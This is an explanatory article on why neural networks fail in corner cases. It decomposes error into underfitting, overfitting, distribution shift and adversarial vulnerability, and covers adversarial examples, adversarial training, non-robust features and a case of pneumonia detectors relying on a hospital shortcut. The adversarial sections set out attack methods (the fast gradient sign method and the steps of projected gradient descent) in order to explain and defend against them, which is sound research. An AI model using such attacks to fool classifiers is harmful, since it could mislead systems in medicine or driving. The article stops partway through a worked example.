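# Why neural networks fail in corner cases: adversarial inputs, distribution shift, overfitting and underfitting

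## What a corner case is and how errors on it arise

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, so nobody writes down the rules that the network follows. Neural networks recognise objects in photographs, read chest X-rays and steer cars, and many give the right answer on the great majority of test examples. But they can fail badly on a corner case, which is a rare or unusual input or combination of conditions on which hardly anybody has tested them.

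*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a paper on the automated testing of neural networks, attributed wrong behaviour in corner cases to causes such as "biased training data, overfitting, and underfitting of the models". Biased training data do not match the conditions of use. Overfitting is, roughly, fitting the training examples too closely, and underfitting is fitting them too loosely. One important source of error is missing from the list. An adversary can search for an input that makes the network err, and often a change too small for a person to notice is enough. Pei and colleagues knew of such inputs but treated them as a limited way of exposing errors, since the tester must either keep the changes invisible or check every result by hand.

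The term "corner case" has no settled meaning. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, found no common definition or agreed threshold of rarity in the literature on driving. They report a distinction in which an edge case has one parameter at an extreme, such as very low visibility, while a corner case combines conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking. Their survey covers both because many writers use the terms interchangeably.

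*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) instead defines a corner case as an input that, together with its label, has a probability near zero under the training data. A foggy street therefore stops being a corner case once the developers add foggy streets to the training data. An earlier taxonomy lists traffic jams as anomalies, although some commercial systems operate only in traffic jams. The data-based definition is precise, but it excludes rare inputs that the training data cover and the network still gets wrong. An underfitted network can fail on such inputs, which is a reason to keep the wider sense of the term.

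### Four errors and their sum

A classifier is a network that assigns each input *x* one label from a fixed list, for instance "cat" or "no cat". To train one, developers collect a training set of examples whose correct label *y* they know. They also choose a loss, a number that is larger the worse the network's answer is. The training procedure then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average loss over the training set. The simplest loss is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. Because this loss is too hard to minimise directly, training normally uses a smoother one.

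The training examples come from a source that produces different kinds of input with different frequencies, called the training distribution, *P*. A test set consists of examples that the developers keep out of training, usually also from *P*. The inputs the system receives in use come from the deployment distribution, *Q*, and any difference between *P* and *Q* is a distribution shift. Covariate shift changes how often each kind of input occurs but not the relation between input and correct label, as when a system trained in sunshine is used in fog. Label shift changes how common each label is but not what the inputs with that label look like, as when a disease becomes more frequent. Concept shift changes the correct answer for the same input. Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022), a practical guide for developers, gives the example of a house that costs far more in New York than one of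 the same size in Detroit.

Four error rates of a classifier *f* follow from these definitions.

- *R*_train is the share of the training set that *f* gets wrong.
- *R*_P is the probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* for a fresh example (*x*, *y*) from *P*.
- *R*_Q is the same probability for an example from *Q*.
- *R*_Q,ε is the probability, for an example (*x*, *y*) from *Q*, that at least one input *x*′ within distance ε of *x* has *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*.

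The perturbation radius ε is the largest change the adversary may make. For images, a common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. One wrong answer within the radius counts as an error on that example, and 1 − *R*_Q,ε is the robust accuracy on *Q*.

The four rates fit into one identity:

*R*_Q,ε = *R*_train + (*R*_P − *R*_train) + (*R*_Q − *R*_P) + (*R*_Q,ε − *R*_Q)

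The equation holds for any four numbers, because everything on the right except *R*_Q,ε cancels. It is useful because each term corresponds to one of the sources of failure. For example, a classifier might err on 1% of its training set, 5% of fresh examples from *P*, 12% of examples from *Q*, and 60% of examples from *Q* when an adversary can change them.

| Term | Source of failure | Percentage points |
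|---|---|---|
| *R*_train | Underfitting | 1 |
| *R*_P − *R*_train | Overfitting | 4 |
| *R*_Q − *R*_P | Distribution shift | 7 |
| *R*_Q,ε − *R*_Q | Adversarial vulnerability | 48 |

Underfitting is a failure to capture the pattern even in the training examples, because the network has too little capacity or too little training. Overfitting is fitting the training examples in a way that makes the error on fresh examples from *P* higher than it need be. It is usually measured by the generalisation gap, *R*_P − *R*_train. The two can occur together, as in Ng's example of a classifier with 15% error on the training examples and 30% on fresh ones. Developers calculate the gap because the two problems have different remedies. Ng's first advice is a larger network for underfitting and more training data for overfitting.

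The online lecture *Bias and variance with mismatched data distributions* offers a close precedent for the first three terms. Its example is a network with 1% error in training and 10% on data from the conditions of use. The second set of examples is new to the network and also comes from a different source. To separate the two effects, the lecture holds back a slice of the training data. If the error on that slice is 9%, most of the rise is due to overfitting; if it is 1.5%, most is due to shift. In practice, this slice supplies the estimate of *R*_P.

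Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) interpret the adversarial term geometrically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. The decision boundary of a two-label classifier is the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one label to the other. The error under attack is the ordinary error plus the adversarial term, which is the probability that an input gets the right label but lies within ε of this boundary. The adversarial term is therefore never negative, and it is zero when ε is zero.

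### What the terms leave open

The identity divides the error into terms but does not identify its causes. A shift term of 7 points means that the error is 7 points higher on *Q* than on *P*. The cause could be fog, a different camera, or reliance on a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicted the label in the training data but no longer does.

The split also depends on the order of the steps. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested hundreds of image classifiers, all trained to resist attack, on ordinary test images and on shifted ones, such as blurred or foggy images and images from other collections. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the adversary could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The model that best withstood this on ordinary images misclassified 29.3% of them under attack and 6.8% without it. On shifted images, it misclassified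 55.6% under attack and 24.0% without it. Its error therefore rose by 48.8 points from ordinary images without an attack to shifted images with one. If the shift comes first, as in the identity, it accounts for 17.2 of those points and the adversary for 31.6. If the attack comes first, the adversary accounts for 22.5 and the shift for 26.3. Neither order is the correct one, so the adversarial term of 48 points in the worked example measures the adversary's effect on shifted data and might be smaller on data from *P*.

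The distinction between distribution shift and adversarial attack depends partly on definition. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) treats adversarially changed inputs as a shifted distribution around the original one. On that view, an adversarial attack is a kind of distribution shift that somebody chooses in order to do harm.

The two middle terms can be negative. In the lecture's example, a speech recogniser has 10% error on fresh examples from the training source but 6% in use, because the training recordings were harder than those from the application. The shift term is then −4 points. The generalisation gap can be negative by chance, if the training examples happen to be harder than the average example from *P*. A positive gap does not prove overfitting in the strict sense, because it does not show that another way of fitting the same examples would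 have done better on fresh ones.

Training error counts as underfitting only to the extent that it exceeds the lowest error any classifier could attain. In Ng's hypothetical speech task, 14% of the clips are so noisy that even people cannot make out the words, so only one percentage point of a 15% training error is avoidable. In recognising cats, where people make almost no mistakes, nearly all of the same 15% would be avoidable.

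The error under attack can also have such a floor. Zhang and colleagues construct a line on which the correct label switches after every stretch of length ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly has an error of 100% under attack, because the adversary can push any point into a neighbouring stretch. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong on half of them with or without an attack, and this is the lowest error attainable under attack. The example is artificial, but it shows that the definition of *R*_Q,ε assumes ε is too small to change the correct label.

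We can only estimate *R*_P, *R*_Q and *R*_Q,ε, and the estimates err in different ways. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, put the sampling error of a test set of 10,000 examples at no more than about one percentage point either way, with 95% confidence. Developers who repeatedly use the same test set and keep the design that scores best on it may be fitting the design to that set, which makes their estimate of *R*_P too low. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) distinguishes this from overfitting to the training set. According to Recht and colleagues, it is unclear for a single model how to separate the effect of reusing a test set from that of a shift between old and new test data.

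The estimate of *R*_Q,ε is the least reliable of the four. Researchers usually obtain it by running attacks, and an attack that finds no wrong answer within the radius does not show that there is none. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a standard benchmark because evaluations often overestimated robustness. When a large study re-examined published results with a stronger set of attacks, almost all the robustness figures fell. If attacks give an estimate of 60% for *R*_Q,ε, the true value on the examples tested is therefore at least 60%.

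### Why average accuracy hides corner cases

All four errors are averages, so a rare type of input counts only in proportion to its frequency. If one type makes up 0.1% of the data and the classifier always gets it wrong, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. Fixing the fault completely would lower a 5.0% error rate to 4.9%. At that error rate, a test set of 10,000 examples has a sampling error of about 0.4 points either way, roughly four times the change. It would contain about ten inputs of that type. A test set of 1,000 would contain one on average, and would have about a 37% chance of containing none.

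By the same arithmetic, a network with a training error of 1% can still fail on every training example of the rare type. The frequency of that type can also change once the network is in use. If it rises to 5% of inputs, these failures contribute 5 percentage points to *R*_Q, and a fault the network already had is counted as distribution shift.

Pei and colleagues illustrate how such a fault survives testing. A network that sorts images into cars and faces might classify a face with a red nose as a car. Tests may have often activated the parts of the network that respond to noses and those that respond to the colour red, but randomly chosen test images will seldom include a red nose.

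In medicine the consequences are more serious. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases, and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Some of these subsets were rare, but others had poor labels or only subtle visual signs of the disease, so rarity does not fully explain the differences.

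Computing the error for each subset separately works if someone has recorded which subset each example belongs to. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which proposes a method for finding subsets without such records, notes that clinically important failures do not always follow the categories available to developers. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language models' accuracy on the worst group often differs sharply from their average accuracy, and that standard leaderboards rarely show this.

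### Specifications and proofs

A test covers only the inputs in the test set. A specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, for instance that the network must label every image within ε of a certain photograph of a cat as "cat". Formal verification either proves mathematically that the network meets the specification for every input in the stated set or finds a counterexample, an input in that set that violates it. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a network that violates the specification, and complete if, given enough time, it can always determine whether the network meets it.

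How much a proof covers depends on the stated set of changes to the input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which a verifier with a time limit of 20 minutes checked 100 images that a classifier had labelled correctly. It certified the classifier on 76 of them against shearing, which slants the picture, up to a size of 0.1, but on only 4 up to a size of 0.2. The verifier may have run out of time on the other 96, so the lack of a certificate does not prove that the classifier fails on them. Proofs therefore give an upper bound on the error under attack for the examples they cover, while attacks give a lower bound.

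## Image classifiers misled by imperceptible changes

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that changes a person can hardly see can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. They searched for the smallest change to each picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, and the search succeeded for every picture and network they tried. AlexNet, one of the strongest classifiers of the time, labeled the altered versions of a set of randomly chosen pictures as ostriches. The changes averaged about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

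Random changes of the same size as adversarial ones cause almost no errors. On MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 made a small network misclassify every training picture. Random noise five times as large made it misclassify only 5% of them. The errors therefore lie in particular directions from the original picture, so ordinary test images, which vary by accident, seldom reveal them.

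Overfitting, an early proposed explanation, does not seem to account for these errors. A network that fits its decision boundary too closely to individual training examples might misclassify images near them, but a network trained on different data would not be expected to make the same errors. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data. The attack also worked on a very simple classifier that underfits and has no generalisation gap, with error rates of 21.2% on its training images and 20% on its test images. Changes averaging 0.14 per pixel were enough to make all its answers wrong.

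### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each input value *x*_i by a weight *w*_i, adds the products and decides by whether the total, *w*·*x*, lies above or below a threshold. Suppose an adversary may change each input value by at most ε. To push the score up as far as possible, the adversary raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. This change is ε·sign(*w*), and its effect is

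*w*·(*x* + ε·sign(*w*)) = *w*·*x* + ε·(|*w*_1| + |*w*_2| + … + |*w*_n|).

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314, changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the score moves it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017, about 55 times less.

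The effect grows with the number of inputs. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph has 150,528 input values. With weights of the same size, the adversary would move the score by 47, while changes with random signs would move it by 0.12. Training may well produce smaller weights for larger pictures, but even if the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs, the adversary's effect still grows with √*n* while the random effect stays the same.

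Neural networks are not linear, but designers build many of them largely from linear pieces because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as if it were linear close to the picture. The gradient of the loss, written ∇_x *L*, lists for each input value how fast the loss rises as that value rises. It takes the place of *w*, and the attack becomes

*x*′ = *x* + ε·sign(∇_x *L*).

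This "fast gradient sign method" needs only one gradient calculation. For a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, the method is exact, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of MNIST digits changed this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people still read such digits easily. The main evidence for the linear explanation is that such a crude approximation works so well.

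The explanation also accounts for transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another. Networks that learn the same task arrive at similar weights, so a change aligned with one network's weights is also roughly aligned with the others'. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier on adversarial examples made for a deeper network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. If extreme non-linearity or overfitting caused these errors, the two models' mistakes should be unrelated.

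Transfer matters for deployed systems because an attacker who cannot see a system's weights can train a substitute, make adversarial examples against it, and try them on the real system. Such attacks are usually weaker than those made with full access to the weights.

It is less clear how linear networks are near a picture. A network built from linear pieces divides its input space into regions and applies a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path from a picture to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many regions. Paths in the direction of the fast gradient sign method also crossed more regions than paths in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. This seems too strong, since a function can cross many regions and remain nearly linear if its slope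 changes little from one to the next. The result does show that no single linear function describes the network everywhere near a picture.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

If the slope changes along the way, an attack should recalculate it after every small step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this method, called projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard way to test classifiers. With a limit ε on the change to each pixel value, it works as follows.

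1. Start from a random point within ε of the original picture.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value now differs from the original by more than ε, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising. Then start again from other random points and keep the worst picture found.

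For example, if ε is 8/255, a pixel with brightness 100 out of 255 may take any value from 92 to 108. With a step of 3, it might start at 103 and move to 106 and then to 109, which the projection sets back to 108. A targeted version of the attack instead lowers the loss for a wrong label the adversary has chosen, so that the network outputs that label.

PGD can stop at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though another picture within the allowed radius has a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues examined this by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will also withstand any other attack that relies only on gradients. They acknowledged that isolated points with a higher loss might exist,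 which only a proof could rule out.

The same attack supplies a method of training. Where ordinary training reduces the average loss, adversarial training looks for weights θ that make the average of the worst losses small:

min_θ E[ max_δ *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

Here E is the average over examples (*x*, *y*) from the training distribution, and δ ranges over all the changes the adversary may make. The inner maximization over δ attacks the current network, and the outer minimization over θ trains the network to resist that attack. In practice, the training program takes a batch of examples, runs PGD on each one and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed pictures. It then attacks the updated network on the next batch. With ten attack steps, each weight update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

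Adversarial training does not guarantee that every allowed attack will fail. That would require a small loss for every allowed change, and PGD only approximates the largest loss. The training still helps considerably. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues, which used the fast gradient sign method, reduced a digit classifier's error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, as expected if the effects of random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out.

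Mądry and colleagues' best networks classified more than 89% of MNIST digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under their strongest attacks. Against attacks transferred from another network, the CIFAR-10 figure was 64%. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary pictures, so underfitting is a more serious problem in adversarial training. The most resistant CIFAR-10 model in the benchmark described in the first section reached about 71% under attack. Training length and the amount of data affect such figures, as discussed in a later section.

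### Features that predict the label but break easily

The linear explanation describes how small changes add up, but not why training gives weight to patterns that small changes can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that these patterns carry real information about the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it.

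Their definitions use two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an input into a number. They shift and scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than 0, if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is at least ρ. Its value then tends to have the same sign as the label.
- A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than 0, if the average is still at least γ when the adversary changes each input so as to make *y*·*f*(*x* + δ) as low as possible.
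- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0, but it is not γ-robustly useful for any γ, even γ = 0.

Suppose *f* averages +0.3 on inputs labeled +1 and −0.3 on inputs labeled −1, which makes it 0.3-useful. If an adversary can move *f* by 0.5 on any input, the average of *y*·*f* falls to −0.2, and the feature now points to the wrong label. A feature with an average of 0.8 would still average 0.3 under the same attack. If the linear score from the earlier example has mean 0 and variance 1, its usefulness cannot exceed 1, so an adversary who can move the score by 0.96 can reduce its usefulness to 0.04 or less.

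Ilyas and colleagues tested whether classifiers use non-robust features by building two training sets that look mislabelled to a person. They took a training picture of a dog, for example, and chose another label, such as "cat". They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", then stored the altered picture with that label. In one set they chose the new label at random for each picture, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, which might change every "dog" to "cat" and every "cat" to "bird". They trained new classifiers on these sets and tested them on normal, correctly labelled pictures.

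| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a set of photographs in nine broad classes. Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet.

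The alterations contained patterns that also occur in normal pictures of the target class, and the new classifiers recognised them there. This is hard to explain by overfitting alone. If the alterations had exploited only accidents of the first classifier or its training sample, a new classifier that learned to recognise them would have done no better than guessing on normal pictures of cats.

In the set with random labels, an alteration might add a faint visible trace of a cat, and the new classifier might learn from that. The set labelled by a fixed rule excludes this possibility because every picture labelled "cat" in it visibly shows a dog. A classifier that relied on visible shapes would call normal dogs cats and get almost every test picture wrong. An accuracy of 43.7% must therefore come from non-robust features, which outweighed visible features that suggested the wrong label.

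In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier to build pictures that keep, as far as possible, only the features this classifier uses. For each original picture, they altered an unrelated one until the two produced matching values in the classifier's second-to-last layer. A new classifier trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack. When they used an ordinary classifier to build the pictures, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. The vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as the training procedure.

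On this account, the generalisation gap and the adversarial term can move in opposite directions, because a non-robust feature that predicts the label on fresh examples lowers *R*_P but also gives the adversary something to reverse. Removing such features can reduce ordinary accuracy, although Ilyas and colleagues also describe data on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Their account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks that learn from the same kind of data tend to find the same features. They trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by examples made for the original network.

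The alterations look like noise, so it is hard to tell from them what non-robust features respond to. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggested that many of these features respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained classifiers on a mislabelled set and tested them on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the non-robust features had nothing to do with visible patterns, accuracy should have been no better than guessing. When the labels were changed by a fixed rule, accuracy was 22% to 24% on a set of photographs in nine classes, about twice the guessing rate, but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10. The evidence for the link is therefore much clearer on the nine-class set.

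### The dispute over non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features exist and that classifiers can use them. They acknowledge that their argument does not show that every adversarial example exploits one. Researchers have since questioned how useful these features are and how many of the errors the features explain.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023; not the group behind the benchmark in the first section) objected that a useful feature should help under more than one method of training. They built pictures with only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them by four methods. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three were self-supervised, so the network learned from unlabelled pictures, for instance by filling in missing parts. They then used a simple linear classifier on top of each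 network to measure how much the network had learned about the classes.

For each of the four training methods, they divided the accuracy after training on one type of feature by the accuracy after training on normal pictures, then took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The earlier work, which trained only with labels, had given almost equal figures of 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

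Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method of training. They use "shortcut" in a wider sense than earlier, because here the training method changes while the data stay the same. Their result is compatible with the original finding, since a pattern can predict the label even if a network trained without labels doesn't learn it. But it undermines the idea that the data alone determine which features a network learns, and it means the explanation of transfer applies only to networks trained in similar ways.

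In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) accept that non-robust features exist but argue that some adversarial examples do not use them. These examples, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit irregularities in one trained network's decision boundary. To tell the two kinds of example apart, they train four more networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights. All the networks should learn the data's predictive features, but an irregularity in one should be absent from the others.

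Their metric first averages the four networks' outputs separately for the original picture and its altered version. It then measures how far apart the two averages are using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Finally, it divides this distance by the average distance between normal pictures of the two classes concerned, such as dogs and cats. A value near 0 means that the alteration hardly changes the other networks' outputs, so the example is a bug. A value of 1 means that it changes them as much as switching to a normal picture of the other class would.

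Two checks support the metric. Crawford and colleagues used a method Preetum Nakkiran devised in 2019 to make bugs, alterations that fool one network but not the others, and built mislabelled training sets from them. A classifier trained on such a set with random labels got only 11.3% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures right, which is close to guessing, so it learned almost nothing about real pictures from the bugs. With ordinary PGD alterations, the figure was 62.0%.

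The other check applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to the altered pictures, as in the network's training. Ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong label about 95% of the time. Of the examples designed not to transfer, about 4% kept the wrong label and 86% went back to the correct one. This suggests that the non-transferring examples depend on something other than real features, which the network had learned to recognise despite such changes.

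Crawford and colleagues then applied the metric to successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. In the table, an example counts as a bug if its metric is below 0.10. The table compares ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that searches for weights at which the loss stays low even when the weights change slightly.

| ε | Bugs among successful attacks, ordinary training | Bugs among successful attacks, sharpness-aware training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, sharpness-aware training |
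|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | 66.5% | 79.1% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

With very small changes, most successful attacks on the ordinary classifier were bugs. At 8/255, the radius common in research on CIFAR-10, nearly all of them used features of the data. The bugs still exist at this radius, because any change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, but PGD mostly finds non-robust features once the radius is large enough. The percentages therefore describe what PGD finds, and a different attack could produce a different mix.

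Sharpness-aware training provides the best evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct. It reduced the share of bugs at small radii, but the average change needed to alter the features of the data remained at about 0.013, or 3/255. Adversarial training raised that figure to about 0.051, or 13/255. It also gave some protection against bugs, which needed larger changes too, but it lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%.

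The metric assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features. If one network learns a real feature that the other four miss, the metric will count an attack on that feature as a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that performance can vary too much between training runs for the assumption to hold. They also acknowledge that bugs and features probably lie on a continuous scale, so the cut-off of 0.10 is a convention.

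Li and colleagues found that classifiers trained on Ilyas and colleagues' "robust" pictures resist attack poorly, and they took this as a sign that robust features alone are not enough. Crawford and colleagues confirmed the weakness. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. But fewer than 10% of the successful attacks at that radius were bugs. The classifier had evidently found non-robust features in pictures meant to exclude them, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a network would do with robust features alone.

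### Features that share neurons

Recent work has looked inside networks for a mechanism. A layer with *d* neurons has room for *d* directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more than *d* features if it lets their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because most features are absent from most inputs, so the overlaps seldom matter. If *a*_i is the strength of feature *i* and *v*_i its direction, with length 1, the network reads feature *j* as

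*a*_j + Σ *a*_i (*v*_j·*v*_i), where the sum runs over all the other features.

The sum is interference from other features. On a normal input it contains few terms, and these partly cancel, but an adversary can choose an input that produces many terms, all with the same sign. If 100 other features each overlap with feature *j* by 0.1, raising each by only 0.05 changes the reading of feature *j* by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

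Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small linear networks with more classes than their narrow layer had dimensions. They used the directions of the features to calculate the most damaging change of a given size, then compared it with the change that PGD found. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For random changes it was 0. The share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike.

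The agreement between PGD and the calculation is weaker evidence than it may seem. In a linear network, the formula for the best attack holds whether or not the features overlap, so a good match mainly shows that PGD works. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that the attack formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted patterns in image classifiers with a modern design, but according to the survey, they compared the attacks with overlaps between classes in the final layer and did not identify the features in earlier layers. They claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

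Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Part of their evidence comes from small artificial networks that store up to 100 features in 20 neurons. Making each feature rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, but dropped when the features formed opposite pairs. The way features overlap must therefore matter as well as the amount. Conversely, when they trained the same kind of network adversarially, superposition fell.

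In a realistic image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test whether greater robustness reduces superposition, but not whether less superposition increases robustness, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in such a network. Nobody can measure it directly either, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoder should do worse when more features share the neurons, and it did better on adversarially trained classifiers, as their theory predicts. But adversarial training may also change the layer's activity in other ways that make it easier to rebuild. The classifier was a ResNet18, which is small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to large models that process both images and text.

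## Pneumonia detectors moved to another hospital

Even without an adversary, a pattern that predicts the label can stop predicting it when the network is used in a new place. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. No patient appeared in both the training and the test data, and they used the Indiana images only for testing.

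Radiology reports indicated pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The hospitals therefore differed in their images, their disease rates and what the label meant, the three kinds of distribution shift described in the first section.

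The network gives each image a score, and a higher score means pneumonia is more likely. The usual measure of such scores is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counted as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

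| Training data | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC at other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The AUC was lower at the other hospital in all five comparisons, and in three of them the drop was too large to attribute to chance. The other two comparisons tested single-hospital networks in Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia, so these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network's AUC of 0.725 runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is wide enough to be consistent with a substantial drop.

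The AUC of 0.931 for the network trained on both hospitals is misleading. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The single-hospital networks had scored 0.802 and 0.750 on the same images, so adding the second hospital's data barely changed how well the network detected pneumonia within either hospital. When Zech and colleagues ranked the pooled test images only by the pneumonia rate of the hospital they came from, without looking at the images, they got an AUC of 0.861.

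### How the hospital becomes a shortcut

A network must recognise the hospital before it can use that hospital's disease rate. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because other parts of the image also identified it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanners, image processing or file compression may leave traces across the whole image.

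Suppose developers pool 1,000 images from hospital A, where 30% of patients are sick, with 1,000 from hospital B, where 2% are. The pool contains 320 sick patients, 300 from A and 20 from B, and 1,680 healthy ones, 700 from A and 980 from B. A network that recognises only the hospital gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one. There are 320 × 1,680 = 537,600 ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one:

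- In 300 × 980 = 294,000 pairs, the sick patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, so the ranking is right.
- In 20 × 700 = 14,000 pairs, it is the other way round and the ranking is wrong.
- In the remaining 229,600 pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as 114,800 correct pairs.

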